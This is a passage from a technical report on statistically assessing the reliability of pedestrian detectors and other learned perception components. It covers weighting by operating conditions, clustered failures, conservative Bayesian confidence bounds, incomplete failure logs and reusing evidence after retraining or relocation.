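The stated uncertainty, *u*, is 0.00174 for the weighted estimate, about 21 times the pooled value of 0.000081. Herd and colleagues argue that the pooled estimate hides uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

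Most of the difference comes from the formula that combines the situations. Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, set it out for two conditions:

u = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + u₀u′.

Here b₁ and b₂ are the beliefs that each condition occurs, u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainties about the result in each, and the last term covers doubt about which condition occurs. If a condition contains *n*ᵢ of the *N* observations, the belief that it occurs is about *n*ᵢ/*N* and the uncertainty in its result is about 2/*n*ᵢ, so their product is about 2/*N* regardless of *n*ᵢ. Adding up *k* conditions therefore gives about *k* times the pooled uncertainty of 2/*N*, before the last term. Five kinds of weather and three times of day would make 15 conditions, which accounts for most of the factor of 21. Splitting the images into 15 random groups would also increase the stated uncertainty about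 15-fold, even though the grouping would add no information about the detector.

Kaplan and colleagues simulated the two-condition case and found that this formula overstates the standard deviation of the result. They also derived the correct variance. For large samples it is approximately

w₁² · λ₁(1 − λ₁)/n₁ + w₂² · λ₂(1 − λ₂)/n₂ + w₁w₂(λ₁ − λ₂)²/N,

where the last term represents uncertainty about the weights. If the weights come from the same observations, so that wᵢ is nᵢ/*N*, the expression reduces to λ(1 − λ)/*N*, the ordinary variance of the pooled estimate. The same holds for more than two conditions.

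The pooled estimate, based on the 24,650 people in the test, has a 95% margin of ±0.6 percentage points. The weighted opinion, read as a distribution, has a margin of ±2.8 points, about what a test of 1,150 people would give. The narrower margin is right for the dataset's own mix of conditions, except that it ignores any correlation between people in the same image. The pooled estimate is misleading for a different mix.

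### The same detector under a foggier profile

Of the 24,650 people in the test, 22 (0.09%) appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. The table below recalculates recall for places where this situation is more common but the mix of other situations is the same. The margins of error don't include uncertainty about the new shares.

| Share of people seen in fog at dawn or dusk | Weighted recall | 95% margin, percentage points |
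|---|---|---|
| 0.09%, as in the dataset | 65.3% | ±0.6 |
| 1% | 65.0% | ±0.6 |
| 10% | 61.3% | ±1.8 |
| 30% | 53.3% | ±5.1 |

At a 10% share, the 22 people in fog account for about nine-tenths of the variance, and the other 24,628 account for the rest. Testing another 200 people in fog at dawn or dusk would narrow the margin considerably, whereas testing more in clear weather would hardly change it. The separate records are most useful here because they show which conditions to test next.

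Herd and colleagues also mention restricting use in situations where evidence is weak. Restricting an emergency brake's use in fog, for example, would make the claim easier to support but leave pedestrians there without its protection.

### Unseen conditions and too many situations

Herd and colleagues give an extreme example of scarce data, in which the test set contained one truck in fog at night and the detector missed it. The plain recall is 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. They prefer the CUBICS result because it doesn't treat one failure as conclusive. The large uncertainty is informative, but the 33% comes entirely from the assumed base rate, because the belief in success is zero after a single miss.

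The base rate is a bigger problem when the claim is strict. With a base rate of one half, each situation starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure. If the pedestrian detector handles 3,000 encounters without a miss, the pooled estimate of its miss rate is 1 in 3,002. If the same encounters are spread evenly over 15 situations, each has 200 and the estimate rises to 1 in 202. If they were spread over the 1,728 combinations of conditions in the stop-sign example, each combination would have fewer than two encounters on average, and the estimated miss rate would be over 25%. The estimate rises even though the detector's record is unchanged, because each new situation adds another imaginary failure.

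Merging situations avoids this but can hide a weakness. Herd and colleagues note that failures may cluster in people wearing dark clothes at night, which dividing the data by weather and time of day doesn't reveal. They suggest hierarchical or factored models as a compromise. For instance, an assessor could assume that fog multiplies the odds of a miss by the same factor at every time of day. With similar assumptions for other weather, five kinds of weather and three times of day require seven numbers instead of 15, and data from foggy afternoons help estimate the odds of a miss on foggy nights. The assumption about fog would be wrong if headlights reflecting off it caused extra misses at night.

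The trial gives no evidence about situations it never included. Without evidence, the detector's probability of failure in those situations could be anything up to 1, so a cautious assessor adds their whole share of use to the overall bound. If 1 encounter in 1,000 occurs in such situations, that share alone equals the detector's entire allowed failure probability.

The trial gives some indication of that share. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that the next encounter belongs to a new situation at roughly the number of situations seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters. Three such situations in 3,000 encounters would suggest a share of 1 in 1,000. The estimate works only if reviewers recognise new situations. If the labels include no category for smoke, for example, reviewers may record a smoky street as fog. Herd and colleagues acknowledge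 the same limitation in CUBICS, whose overall estimate covers only the situations that engineers have defined.

### When the context is wrong

A few images labelled with the wrong conditions can change the estimate for a rare situation. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving up to half of the clear-day results into the records for snow at night and fog at dawn or dusk. The estimates for both became too optimistic, and the one based on the smaller record was more sensitive to the misplaced results.

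If only 1% of the people seen on clear days are mislabelled as seen in fog, the foggy record gains 42 people, of whom the detector found about 27. This raises the estimated recall in fog from 25% to 50%. If 5% are mislabelled, the estimate rises to 61%.

In Herd and colleagues' formula, *u* can only fall as the number of observations grows, so results put in the wrong record can create false precision. Herd and colleagues conclude the opposite, reporting that uncertainty increases as more results are misfiled. In the example, *u* for fog falls from 0.083 to 0.030 when 1% of the clear-day results are added to the fog record by mistake, and to 0.008 when 5% are. The fog record is then wrong but appears well supported. Records for rare conditions are short, so reviewers can check every label in them by hand. At the 1% error rate, they would have to look at 64 people.

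Splitting observations between situations doesn't fully solve the problem. The split uses the probability of each context but ignores the result, even though a miss is itself evidence of fog if the detector performs worse in fog. Take the earlier case, with an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog, and suppose the detector misses 35% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog. After a miss, Bayes' rule raises the probability of fog to

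0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.35) ≈ 35%.

CUBICS would still assign only 20% of the miss to fog. Over many uncertain observations, this makes the two situations look more alike than they are and makes the detector look better in fog than it is. The simulation with known failure rates couldn't reveal this error because the situation was always certain.

### Profiles that drift

A correct profile can become wrong over time. In the inland city, 2% of encounters over a year are in fog, but they may all occur in November and December. If those two months contain a sixth of the year's encounters, 12% of the encounters in them are in fog. The first detector misses 1 person in 50 in fog, so it misses about 1 in 1,680 overall during the year but 1 in 390 during those months, and the claim has to state which period it covers.

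Lasting changes are harder to notice. Suppose the fog share was 2% for three years and then rose to 5%, above the detector's limit of about 4%. A year later, the average over all four years is only 2.75%. If the assessor reduces the weight of old data by 10% a month, the estimate is about 4.2%, which is above the limit. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continuously during operation and using a method to detect sudden changes. Estimating the profile takes relatively little work because nobody has to check whether the detector was right in each encounter.

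The failure rates within each situation can also drift, for example as the camera lens becomes scratched. CUBICS gives old and new results equal weight, which Herd and colleagues admit can make it overconfident, and they propose discounting old results in future versions. But if fog is rare, most of the labelled encounters in fog may be years old, and discounting them widens the bound even if the detector performs as well as before. An assessor can avoid some of this widening by updating the weather shares quickly but keeping old fog results until there are signs that the detector's performance in fog has changed.

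## Clustered failures and incomplete failure records

The trial lengths calculated so far assume that encounters are independent, meaning that a miss in one doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next. Camera frames clearly aren't independent, and whole encounters may not be either. The calculations also assume a complete record of the failures, but some logs contain only a total.

### Why successive frames are not independent trials

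A pedestrian half hidden behind a van in one frame is usually still half hidden a tenth of a second later, in the same clothes and light, so a detector that misses her in the first frame will probably miss her in the next.

All four trackers that Bloomfield and colleagues list show this effect on the MOT16 tracking benchmark. The test videos contain 759 tracked people, who appear in an average of about 240 frames each. The table compares the share of single-frame appearances that each tracker missed with the share of people it "mostly lost", or missed for more than 80% of their time in view.

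| Tracker | Single appearances missed | People mostly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted Multicut and Person Re-identification | 24.4% | 21.9% |
| Person of Interest | 25.0% | 19.0% |
| Non-uniform hypergraph tracker | 44.8% | 36.9% |
| Customized Multi-Person Tracker | 47.6% | 39.9% |

If the first tracker's misses were independent, it would "mostly lose" only about 1 in 33,000 people in view for 12 frames, and far fewer of those in view for 240. It actually mostly lost more than one in five people. If those people appeared in as many frames as everyone else, they account for at least 17.5 percentage points of the 24.4% miss rate, or over 70% of all misses.

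In *GateTrace*, He, Yu and Wong (2026) tested the effect of clustering directly, using software that counts people crossing a virtual line in videos of crowds. In one experiment, they deleted half of each person's hand-labelled positions and gave the software the rest. The software counted 89.6% of the crossings when they spread the deletions out, but about 22% when they deleted the same number of positions in unbroken runs. Part of this drop occurs because the software discards its record of which side of the line a person was on after a gap of more than half a second, though many systems that act on camera images have such a time limit.

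Tracking software can fill short gaps in detection by predicting where a person has gone, but it usually fails over long gaps. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave seven trackers the same detections from a robot moving among pedestrians. After one second without a detection, the best tracker had correctly identified and located the person throughout that second in 45% of cases, and five of the seven had done so in less than 1%.

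### How counting frames inflates the evidence

Suppose the pedestrian detector makes no misses in 250 encounters of 12 frames each. An assessor who treats the 3,000 frames as independent would claim, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 per frame. If the detector tends to find a person in either all 12 frames or none, the trial contains only 250 independent results, and the bound is about 1 in 84. Doubling the camera's frame rate would double the apparent evidence, even though the number of encounters would stay the same.

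Counting frames as encounters can also make a short trial seem to complete an argument that started from the development record. With 90% prior confidence in the engineering goal, conservative Bayesian inference requires 830 clean encounters to reach 95%. A trial of 70 encounters contains 840 frames, which looks like enough, but the 70 encounters raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to only 90.6%.

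When the frames are partly correlated, statisticians often use an effective sample size,

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where N is the number of frames, m is the number per encounter and ρ is the correlation between results in the same encounter. Take 1,000 pedestrians in 12 frames each and a recall of 87%. Treating all 12,000 appearances as independent gives a margin of ±0.6 percentage points. If ρ is 0.8, they are equivalent to about 1,220 independent appearances, and the margin is ±1.9 points.

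An assessor can also avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole recordings instead of individual events, which keeps related results together. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados calculated their intervals this way, although their 27 video sequences are a small number of independent units.

Encounters can cluster because a dirty lens or a foggy morning can affect 50 in a row, and a test route may pass the same bus stop every day. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, say that independence is usually justified on the grounds that demands are rare and that both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. The detector's surroundings don't reset between pedestrians, even if its software does, because the same weather can affect many encounters.

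### A model of clustered misses

Salako and Zhao represent clustering with a model that the statistician J. Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the overall failure probability *x* and the probability *λ* that one failure directly follows another. To keep the overall rate at *x*, the chance of a failure after a success must be

(1 − λ)x / (1 − x).

If *λ* equals *x*, the results are independent. If *λ* is larger, failures come in clusters with an average length of 1/(1 − *λ*), and successes cluster too. If *λ* is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate.

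A small change in *λ* can have a large effect. In the stopped-vehicle case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 14 consecutive missed frames lead to a crash. A detector that misses 10% of frames independently has a 1 in 100 trillion chance of missing the next 14. With the same miss rate and a *λ* of 0.9, the chance is about 1 in 39.

In a trial, clustering makes it easier for a bad detector to pass. The chance of *n* encounters without a miss is

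(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss if its misses are independent. If the misses come in clusters of ten on average, the chance is 74%. In the extreme case, *λ* equals 1 and a cluster never ends. The detector then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing everyone in the trial and otherwise misses no one, so it has a 99.9% chance of passing a trial of any length.

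### When a longer clean trial lowers confidence

An assessor rarely knows *λ*, but can state a probability *φ* that misses are positively correlated. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the least favourable prior that fits this doubt as well as the beliefs about *θ* and *ε*. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao solve this problem for several kinds of trial result. After *n* encounters without a miss, and with *φ* no greater than 1 − *θ*, the lowest posterior confidence is approximately

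θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + φ(1 − p)].

The first two terms in the denominator represent the good and bad detectors from the original two-point prior. The third represents a bad detector whose failure clusters never end. The table applies the formula to the pedestrian detector, with *θ* at 0.9, a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a bound of 1 in 1,000.

| Prior doubt *φ* | Clean encounters for 95% confidence | Highest confidence | Clean encounters at the peak | Confidence falls below 95% again after |
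|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | Approaches 100% | No peak | Never |
| 0.1% | 845 | 99.8% | 6,800 | 38,600 |
| 1% | 1,010 | 98.1% | 4,400 | 15,600 |
| 5% | Never reached | 92.9% | 2,200 | Not applicable |

A small doubt hardly changes the length of a short trial. But with any doubt above zero, additional clean encounters eventually lower the worst-case confidence, and if the doubt exceeds about 3%, no clean trial can raise that confidence to 95%.

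Confidence falls because even a good detector should miss someone eventually. A detector that exactly meets the goal of 1 miss in 10,000 has only a 0.7% chance of completing 50,000 encounters without a miss. The bad detector with endless clusters has a 99.9% chance, so it is about 150 times more likely to produce a clean record. With a doubt of 1%, the assessor initially considered the good detector 90 times more probable than this bad one. The clean trial reverses those odds, and worst-case confidence falls to 38%.

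Salako and Zhao first found this rise and fall using full prior distributions for a nuclear protection system. They proved that it occurs whenever the assessor allows for positive correlation. Negative correlation has no noticeable effect after a clean trial, because a detector that alternates between hits and misses is unlikely to produce one.

Salako and Muhammad found the same pattern in 2026 with a more detailed model, in which the chance of each kind of error depends on whether the last decision was right, a false alarm or a miss. They varied the assessor's confidence in independence and calculated the lowest posterior confidence after runs without a failure. Whenever they allowed any doubt about independence, this lowest value eventually fell towards zero, though it fell later when the assessor was more confident in independence and in the engineering goal.

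Counterintuitively, a detector can look worse because it keeps working. According to Salako and Zhao, this is because something other than reliability may be producing the successes. The encounters may be unusually easy, the selection procedure may leave out difficult ones, or the reviewers may fail to recognise misses. Ten thousand more encounters selected and reviewed in the same way would not help rule out these possibilities.

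An endless cluster is still an extreme assumption for a camera driven through many towns over several months. Under the Klotz model, clean encounters keep raising confidence if clusters of misses are shorter on average than *p*/*ε*, which is ten encounters here. A bad detector then starts new clusters more often than a good detector misses anyone, so a long clean record is more likely to come from a good one. If the assessor could show that clusters average no more than five encounters, they could reach 95% confidence after about 2,200 clean encounters, even with a 5% doubt. Spreading the trial over many days and routes makes this limit easier to defend.

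Worst-case confidence also does not fall if the system might be perfect. If the 90% prior confidence were that the detector never fails, a doubt of 1% would make worst-case confidence level off at 98.9%. This argument can help in assessing simple protection software, but not a learned pedestrian detector.

A small doubt about independence can raise a bound abruptly. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software completes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are assumed to be independent, the 99% bound on its failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. A prior doubt of about a third of one percent raises the bound to roughly 1 in 10. At that point the possibility of clustered failures alone accounts for the full 1% of doubt that a 99% bound allows, and raising the bound slightly doesn't remove that doubt.

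### How misses change the picture

A single miss followed by successful detections rules out endless clusters, because a detector with such clusters would have missed every pedestrian after the first. A trial with one miss can therefore support more confidence than a trial of the same length with no misses. The table shows the worst-case confidence for the pedestrian detector with a doubt of 1% and a lower limit of 1 miss in 100,000, assuming the miss occurs somewhere in the middle of the trial.

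| Encounters | No misses | One miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 99.6% |
| 150,000 | Almost 0% | 10% |

Salako and Zhao report that confidence can approach certainty after a few failures. The last row shows that this doesn't continue indefinitely when the goal is above zero. A detector that just meets the goal would miss about 15 people in 150,000 encounters, so a record with only one miss again suggests clustering.

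Worst-case confidence also depends on the order of the misses. Suppose the detector misses two people in 20,000 encounters. If the misses are far apart, worst-case confidence is 99.6%. If one directly follows the other, it is below 1%, because a good detector with independent misses is extremely unlikely to miss twice in a row. The worst prior assigns all the clustering to bad detectors, so an assessor with evidence that good detectors also have clustered misses would calculate a higher confidence. A log that records only "two misses in 20,000" isn't enough for this calculation because it omits when the misses occurred.

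In the Klotz model, the chance of a miss depends only on the previous encounter, and the type of correlation stays the same throughout the trial. The model therefore can't represent a detector that is reliable all summer and fails repeatedly in November.

### Redundant sensors that fail together

Designers often add sensors so that one can make up for another's misses. The Adelard report considers five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9. If the car accepts the majority's answer, it finds a pedestrian when at least three sensors do, so the recall is

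0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991.

Now suppose all five sensors miss the same 5% of pedestrians, perhaps because parked vans hide them. Each sensor still has an overall recall of 0.9, so it must find about 94.7% of the remaining pedestrians. The majority finds 99.87% of those, so its overall recall is 0.95 × 0.9987, or about 0.949. The share of missed pedestrians rises from 0.9% to 5.1%, and adding more sensors that miss the same pedestrians cannot reduce it below 5%.

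The Adelard report also gives 0.991 as the majority's precision, assuming each sensor has a precision of 0.9. But precision also depends on how often a pedestrian is present and whether the sensors raise false alarms together. Suppose pedestrians are present in 1,000 of 10,000 moments, and each sensor finds 900 of them and raises 100 false alarms. If the false alarms are independent, the majority raises about one false alarm in 80,000 moments, and its precision is above 99.9%. If all five sensors mistake the same 100 posters for people, the majority's precision is 90.8%. The report's 0.991 is correct if the sensors are independent and pedestrians are present exactly half the time.

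Bloomfield and colleagues say that independence needs evidence, and they distinguish two threats to it. If the training data for all the sensors omit a kind of object, the sensors may consistently fail to recognise it. Rain can also weaken every sensor, but Bloomfield and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be less consistent and therefore easier to identify by comparing the sensors.

Inconsistent errors still coincide more often than independence predicts, because some pedestrians are harder for every sensor to find. Results from He and colleagues allow an estimate of the size of this effect. In two of their videos, the tracker ByteTrack missed 144 of 724 crossings, or 20%. It missed 54% of crossings by mostly hidden people and 2% of those by clearly visible people. If a second system had the same miss rate in each of the study's four visibility bands, and failed independently of ByteTrack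 within each band, both would miss the same 8.1% of crossings. Multiplying their overall miss rates would predict only 4.0%.

Assessors could try to measure how often all the sensors miss the same pedestrian, but this saves little testing. To show with 95% confidence that the sensors together miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent encounters, with at least one sensor finding the pedestrian in each. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports someone, this is the same test they would run on the combined system. The calculation for independent sensors gives a much stronger result only because it assumes that the sensors' misses are unrelated, which the trial would have to establish.

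### Logs that don't record the type of failure

Many logs show that a sensor failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad studied how this missing detail affects conservative Bayesian inference, again using their monitor of a car's planned manoeuvres. Each of the monitor's decisions is correct, a false alarm or a miss. The claim is that *f* + *m* is at most *p*, where *f* is the probability of a false alarm, *m* is the probability of a miss and *p* is the bound.

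For a log with *j* false alarms and *k* misses in *n* decisions, the probability of the observed sequence is

fʲ · mᵏ · (1 − f − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ⁻ᵏ.

If the log shows only the total number of failures, the probability becomes

(f + m)ʲ⁺ᵏ · (1 − f − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ⁻ᵏ.

If there are no failures, both formulas reduce to (1 − *f* − *m*)ⁿ, so the missing detail does not affect the result. If there is a failure, the result also depends on what the assessor believed about the lowest possible failure rates. Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, one for each combination of log and prior belief. All four assume a prior confidence *θ* that the sum of the two rates meets the engineering goal.

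| Prior belief about the lowest possible rates | Log shows only the total | Log shows each failure's type |
|---|---|---|
| The sum has a lower limit above zero | The monitor can regain 95% confidence after a failure | Confidence falls to zero and can't recover |
| Each rate has its own lower limit above zero | The monitor can regain 95% confidence after a failure | The monitor can regain it, but may need far more successes |

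Confidence falls to zero in the top right cell because the assessor hasn't ruled out a good monitor that makes only one kind of error. Suppose the log shows a false alarm. In the worst case, all the good monitors the assessor had in mind sometimes miss but never raise false alarms, so the observed false alarm rules them all out, just as a miss rules out every good detector when the lower limit is zero.

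Setting a separate lower limit for each rate prevents this. Such limits are supported by evidence that published detectors make both kinds of error. The limit on false alarms also requires evidence of how often there is no danger, because *f* is a share of all decisions.

The amount of extra evidence needed after a failure depends on how close the claimed bound is to the engineering goal. The table shows how many further successes the monitor needs to regain 95% confidence after one failure, with *θ* at 0.9 and a separate lower limit for each rate. The first two rows use the pedestrian detector's goal of 1 in 10,000 and a lower limit of 1 in 200,000 for each kind of error. The last row is from Salako and Muhammad's example, with a goal of about 1 in 9 billion and limits of 10⁻¹⁵.

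| Claimed bound | Successes before the failure | Further successes, type unknown | Further successes, type known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10,000 | 830 | 4,570 | 5,880 |
| 1.1 in 10,000 | 74,700 | 9,500 | 304,000 |
| Within 1% of the goal | 900 billion | 9 billion | 10 trillion |

In the last row, the requirement calculated from the less detailed log is about a thousand times too low. When the claim is ten times weaker than the goal, the difference is less than a third. The factor of a thousand therefore applies to very strict claims near the engineering goal and isn't a general correction for incomplete logs.

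### Taking the lowest result over all possible splits

When a log records only the total number of failures, and not how many were false alarms or misses, an assessor can be cautious about the prior and still be too optimistic. For any fixed prior, the confidence calculated from the total is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible split, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every split and using the lowest.

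Suppose the log shows two failures in 10,060 decisions, with the same beliefs and limits as in the first row of the table. Using only the total, worst-case confidence in the bound of 1 in 1,000 is 95%. The possible splits give the following results:

| False alarms | Misses | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 2 | 66% |

The defensible figure is 66%. If the assessor had set a limit only on the sum of the two rates, all three splits would give zero.

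Recovering the missing detail may take much less work than running more trials. If the car stored video of both failures, reviewers could classify them in minutes, and finding one of each kind would restore the 95%. If the recordings are gone and the claim is only about misses, as it is for the pedestrian detector, the assessor can treat each unclassified failure as a miss, provided encounters are independent.

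## Carrying evidence over to a retrained model or a new place

Suppose 830 encounters without a miss have raised confidence in the pedestrian detector's claimed bound from 90% to 95%. The developers then retrain the detector on more images, or the carmaker starts selling the car in another country. Either way, the 830 encounters are no longer a sample of what the assessor wants to predict.

The strict approach to a retrained model or a new place is to collect the evidence again from scratch. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, which they find too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out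 how much less weight it should carry.

### What retraining can break

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip this way. Positive flips go in the other direction, so

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

A rise in accuracy shows only that more answers changed from wrong to right (positive flips) than from right to wrong (negative flips). *MUSCLE* (2024) measured accuracy and flips when language models were updated. On one multiple-choice test, replacing Meta's Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers were negative flips. On another test, replacing Microsoft's Phi 1.5 with Phi 2 raised accuracy by eight percentage points, with a negative flip rate of 3.1%. The study found more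 negative flips where the gain in accuracy was smaller. The highest negative flip rates exceeded 60%, although some tasks use a continuous score, which picks up even slight changes.

Flips can occur even between two models that differ only in the random numbers that started their training, according to *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021). *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes updates in which a larger training set improves accuracy but still produces many negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that most negative flips in image classifiers occur near the boundaries between classes, which move when developers add new classes. An update can also make a model vulnerable to small deliberate input changes that the old one withstood, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure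 Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes, so a robustness proof for the old detector doesn't cover its successor.

The measured rates come from text questions and don't predict how often a pedestrian detector would flip. But every negative flip is a miss, so a rate as low as 1 in 500 encounters would break the claimed bound of 1 miss in 1,000, even if the new detector found everyone the old one had missed.

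Developers can look for flips by running the new detector on the stored video of the old trial. 830 replayed encounters without a miss are as informative as 830 new ones if the video is complete, the camera is unchanged, and nobody used the encounters to train or select the new model. Developers often use them, because road recordings are valuable training data. A new city also has no recordings to replay. In those cases the assessor needs an argument that connects the old record to the new situation.

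### The two-version theorem

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends conservative Bayesian inference to two unknown failure probabilities, X for the old version or place and Y for the new. The assessor still has prior confidence *θ* that the old version meets the engineering goal *ε*, and a lower limit *p*ₗ for both. The additional belief is

Pr(Y ≤ X) = φ,

the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. As long as *φ* is greater than 1 − *θ*, the least favourable prior has three points. The table shows them for the pedestrian detector, with *θ* at 0.9, *φ* at 0.99 and a lower limit of 1 in 100,000.

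| Possibility | Old version misses | New version misses | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both just meet the goal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | θ + φ − 1 = 89% |
| Both just break the bound | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 − θ = 10% |
| The old one is as good as possible, the new one just breaks the bound | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 − φ = 1% |

After *n* clean encounters with the old version and *m* with the new one, these possibilities have the weights

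G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ⁺ᵐ,

B₁ = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ,

B₂ = (1 − φ)(1 − pₗ)ⁿ(1 − p)ᵐ,

and the lowest posterior confidence in the new version is G / (G + B₁ + B₂). If *φ* is 1 − *θ* or less, it is zero.

The old trial reduces B₁, because a bad old detector would probably have missed someone. It barely reduces B₂, the term for the case where the old detector was excellent and the change made it bad. Only encounters with the new version can reduce B₂.

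The study applies the theorem to self-driving cars that have covered 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that the old version is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse (*φ* = 1), the new version needs no further miles. It needs about 19 million if *φ* is 0.99, and about 170 million if *φ* is 0.8 (the formula gives 177 million).

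For the pedestrian detector, after 830 clean encounters with the old model, the new one still needs about 240 if *φ* is 0.99, or about 2,200 if it is 0.8. The second figure is far more than the 830 the old model needed, even though the new model is probably no worse, because the old model's trial started from 90% confidence in that model, while a *θ* of 0.9 and a *φ* of 0.8 guarantee only 70% in the new one. An assessor with separate grounds for 90% confidence in the new model could ignore the old trial and finish in 830 encounters. For that assessor, using the old record would save time only if *φ* were above about 0.96. The study advises against simply discarding existing knowledge, but considers it informative to compare the two results.

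A *φ* of 0.99 is hard to justify. Using the same formula as for the track record of comparable detectors, an assessor would need 98 earlier retrainings, none of which had made the detector worse. The assessor would also need failure rates from before and after each retraining, measured precisely enough to show this. A record of 19 successes in 20 retrainings gives a *φ* of 0.91, and the new model then needs about 1,350 encounters.

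### Too good to be true

As the old model's clean record gets longer, the amount of testing that the new model needs first falls and then rises. The table shows how many clean encounters the new model needs for 95% confidence in the bound of 1 in 1,000.

| Clean encounters with the old model | φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.95 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | 950 | 1,340 | 2,330 |
| 830 | 0 | 240 | 910 | 2,180 |
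| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,120 | 2,880 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 3,280 | 5,120 | 6,880 |

With *φ* at 0.99, the new model needs no trial if the old one has completed between about 1,140 and 17,200 encounters without a miss. If the old model has completed more than that, the new one does need a trial, and the required length grows with the old record. With *φ* at 0.8, the new model needs a trial of at least about 2,150 encounters, however long the old record is.

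*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calls this the "too good to be true" case. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 is about 90 times more likely to complete 50,000 encounters without a miss than one that just meets the goal. The long record is therefore evidence that the old detector was much better than its goal. But under the worst prior, a detector that good always has a bad successor, so the same record lowers confidence in the new model.

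Few engineers would reason this way about a real update. The prior is still consistent with the stated belief, because *φ* is an average over all the failure rates that the old model might have. An assessor who states *φ* hasn't committed to any particular confidence in the new model if the old one turns out to be exceptionally good.

### Improvements that hold whatever the old failure rate was

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the reversal by strengthening the belief. Under "unconditional improvement", the assessor has confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse *for every possible failure rate of the old one*. They also assume prior confidence *θ* that each version meets the goal, and concentrate on cases in which *φ* is higher than *θ*. As the old clean record grows, the lowest confidence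 in the new version then approaches

φ(1 − ε)ᵐ / [φ(1 − ε)ᵐ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵐ].

This is the single-version formula with *φ* in place of *θ*. If *φ* is 0.99, a long enough old record gives almost 99% confidence before the new detector has encountered any pedestrians. The theorem covers only the limit as the old record grows, so it doesn't give the confidence that 830 old encounters would support.

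Salako and colleagues give an example that supports the stronger belief, in which developers add an independent safety monitor that can also trigger the protective action. The new system then fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so its failure probability can't be higher, whatever the old system's was. Some doubt remains because added safety devices occasionally do harm. In another of their examples, developers build a replacement using methods that usually produce better systems. This supports only the weaker belief, because the replacement may be unusually poor for the methods used, or the old system may have turned out unusually well despite worse methods.

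A retrained detector resembles the replacement. Developers can't correct one error in a neural network and be sure that nothing else has changed, and negative flips are direct evidence that the new model's failures aren't a subset of the old one's. Developers could get closer to unconditional improvement by running the old detector alongside the new one and braking if either reports a pedestrian. The pair would find everyone the old detector finds, unless running two models slows the computer too much. It would also produce every false alarm that either model produces, so the old detector's record would support a claim about missed pedestrians but not one about ghost braking.

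In the Adelard report, Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that developers of learned components can use data from earlier versions. The later theorems show that such data can count, but much of the doubt remains for ordinary retraining. With *φ* at 0.8, the 830 old encounters replace about 150 new ones. With *φ* at 0.99 they replace about 710, but the argument then depends almost entirely on a belief about retraining that few developers have the records to justify.

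### Moving to a new place

A change of place can be easier to argue about than a retrained model, because the model stays the same and the assessor may know how the conditions differ. Salako and colleagues consider a test environment with a higher proportion of difficult demands than actual use. If the failure probability for each type of demand is the same in both environments, the overall failure probability, which weights each type by how often it occurs, must be lower in use.

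For example, an assessor can conclude that the detector will be safer in the inland city than in the foggy harbour city without knowing its miss rates in fog and in clear weather. The assessor needs to know only that fog is the harder condition and that each rate is the same in both cities. The second requirement is easy to overlook, and it may not hold if inland pedestrians wear different clothes or cross the road in different places. If the detector moved from the inland city to the harbour city instead, its old record would offer little support.

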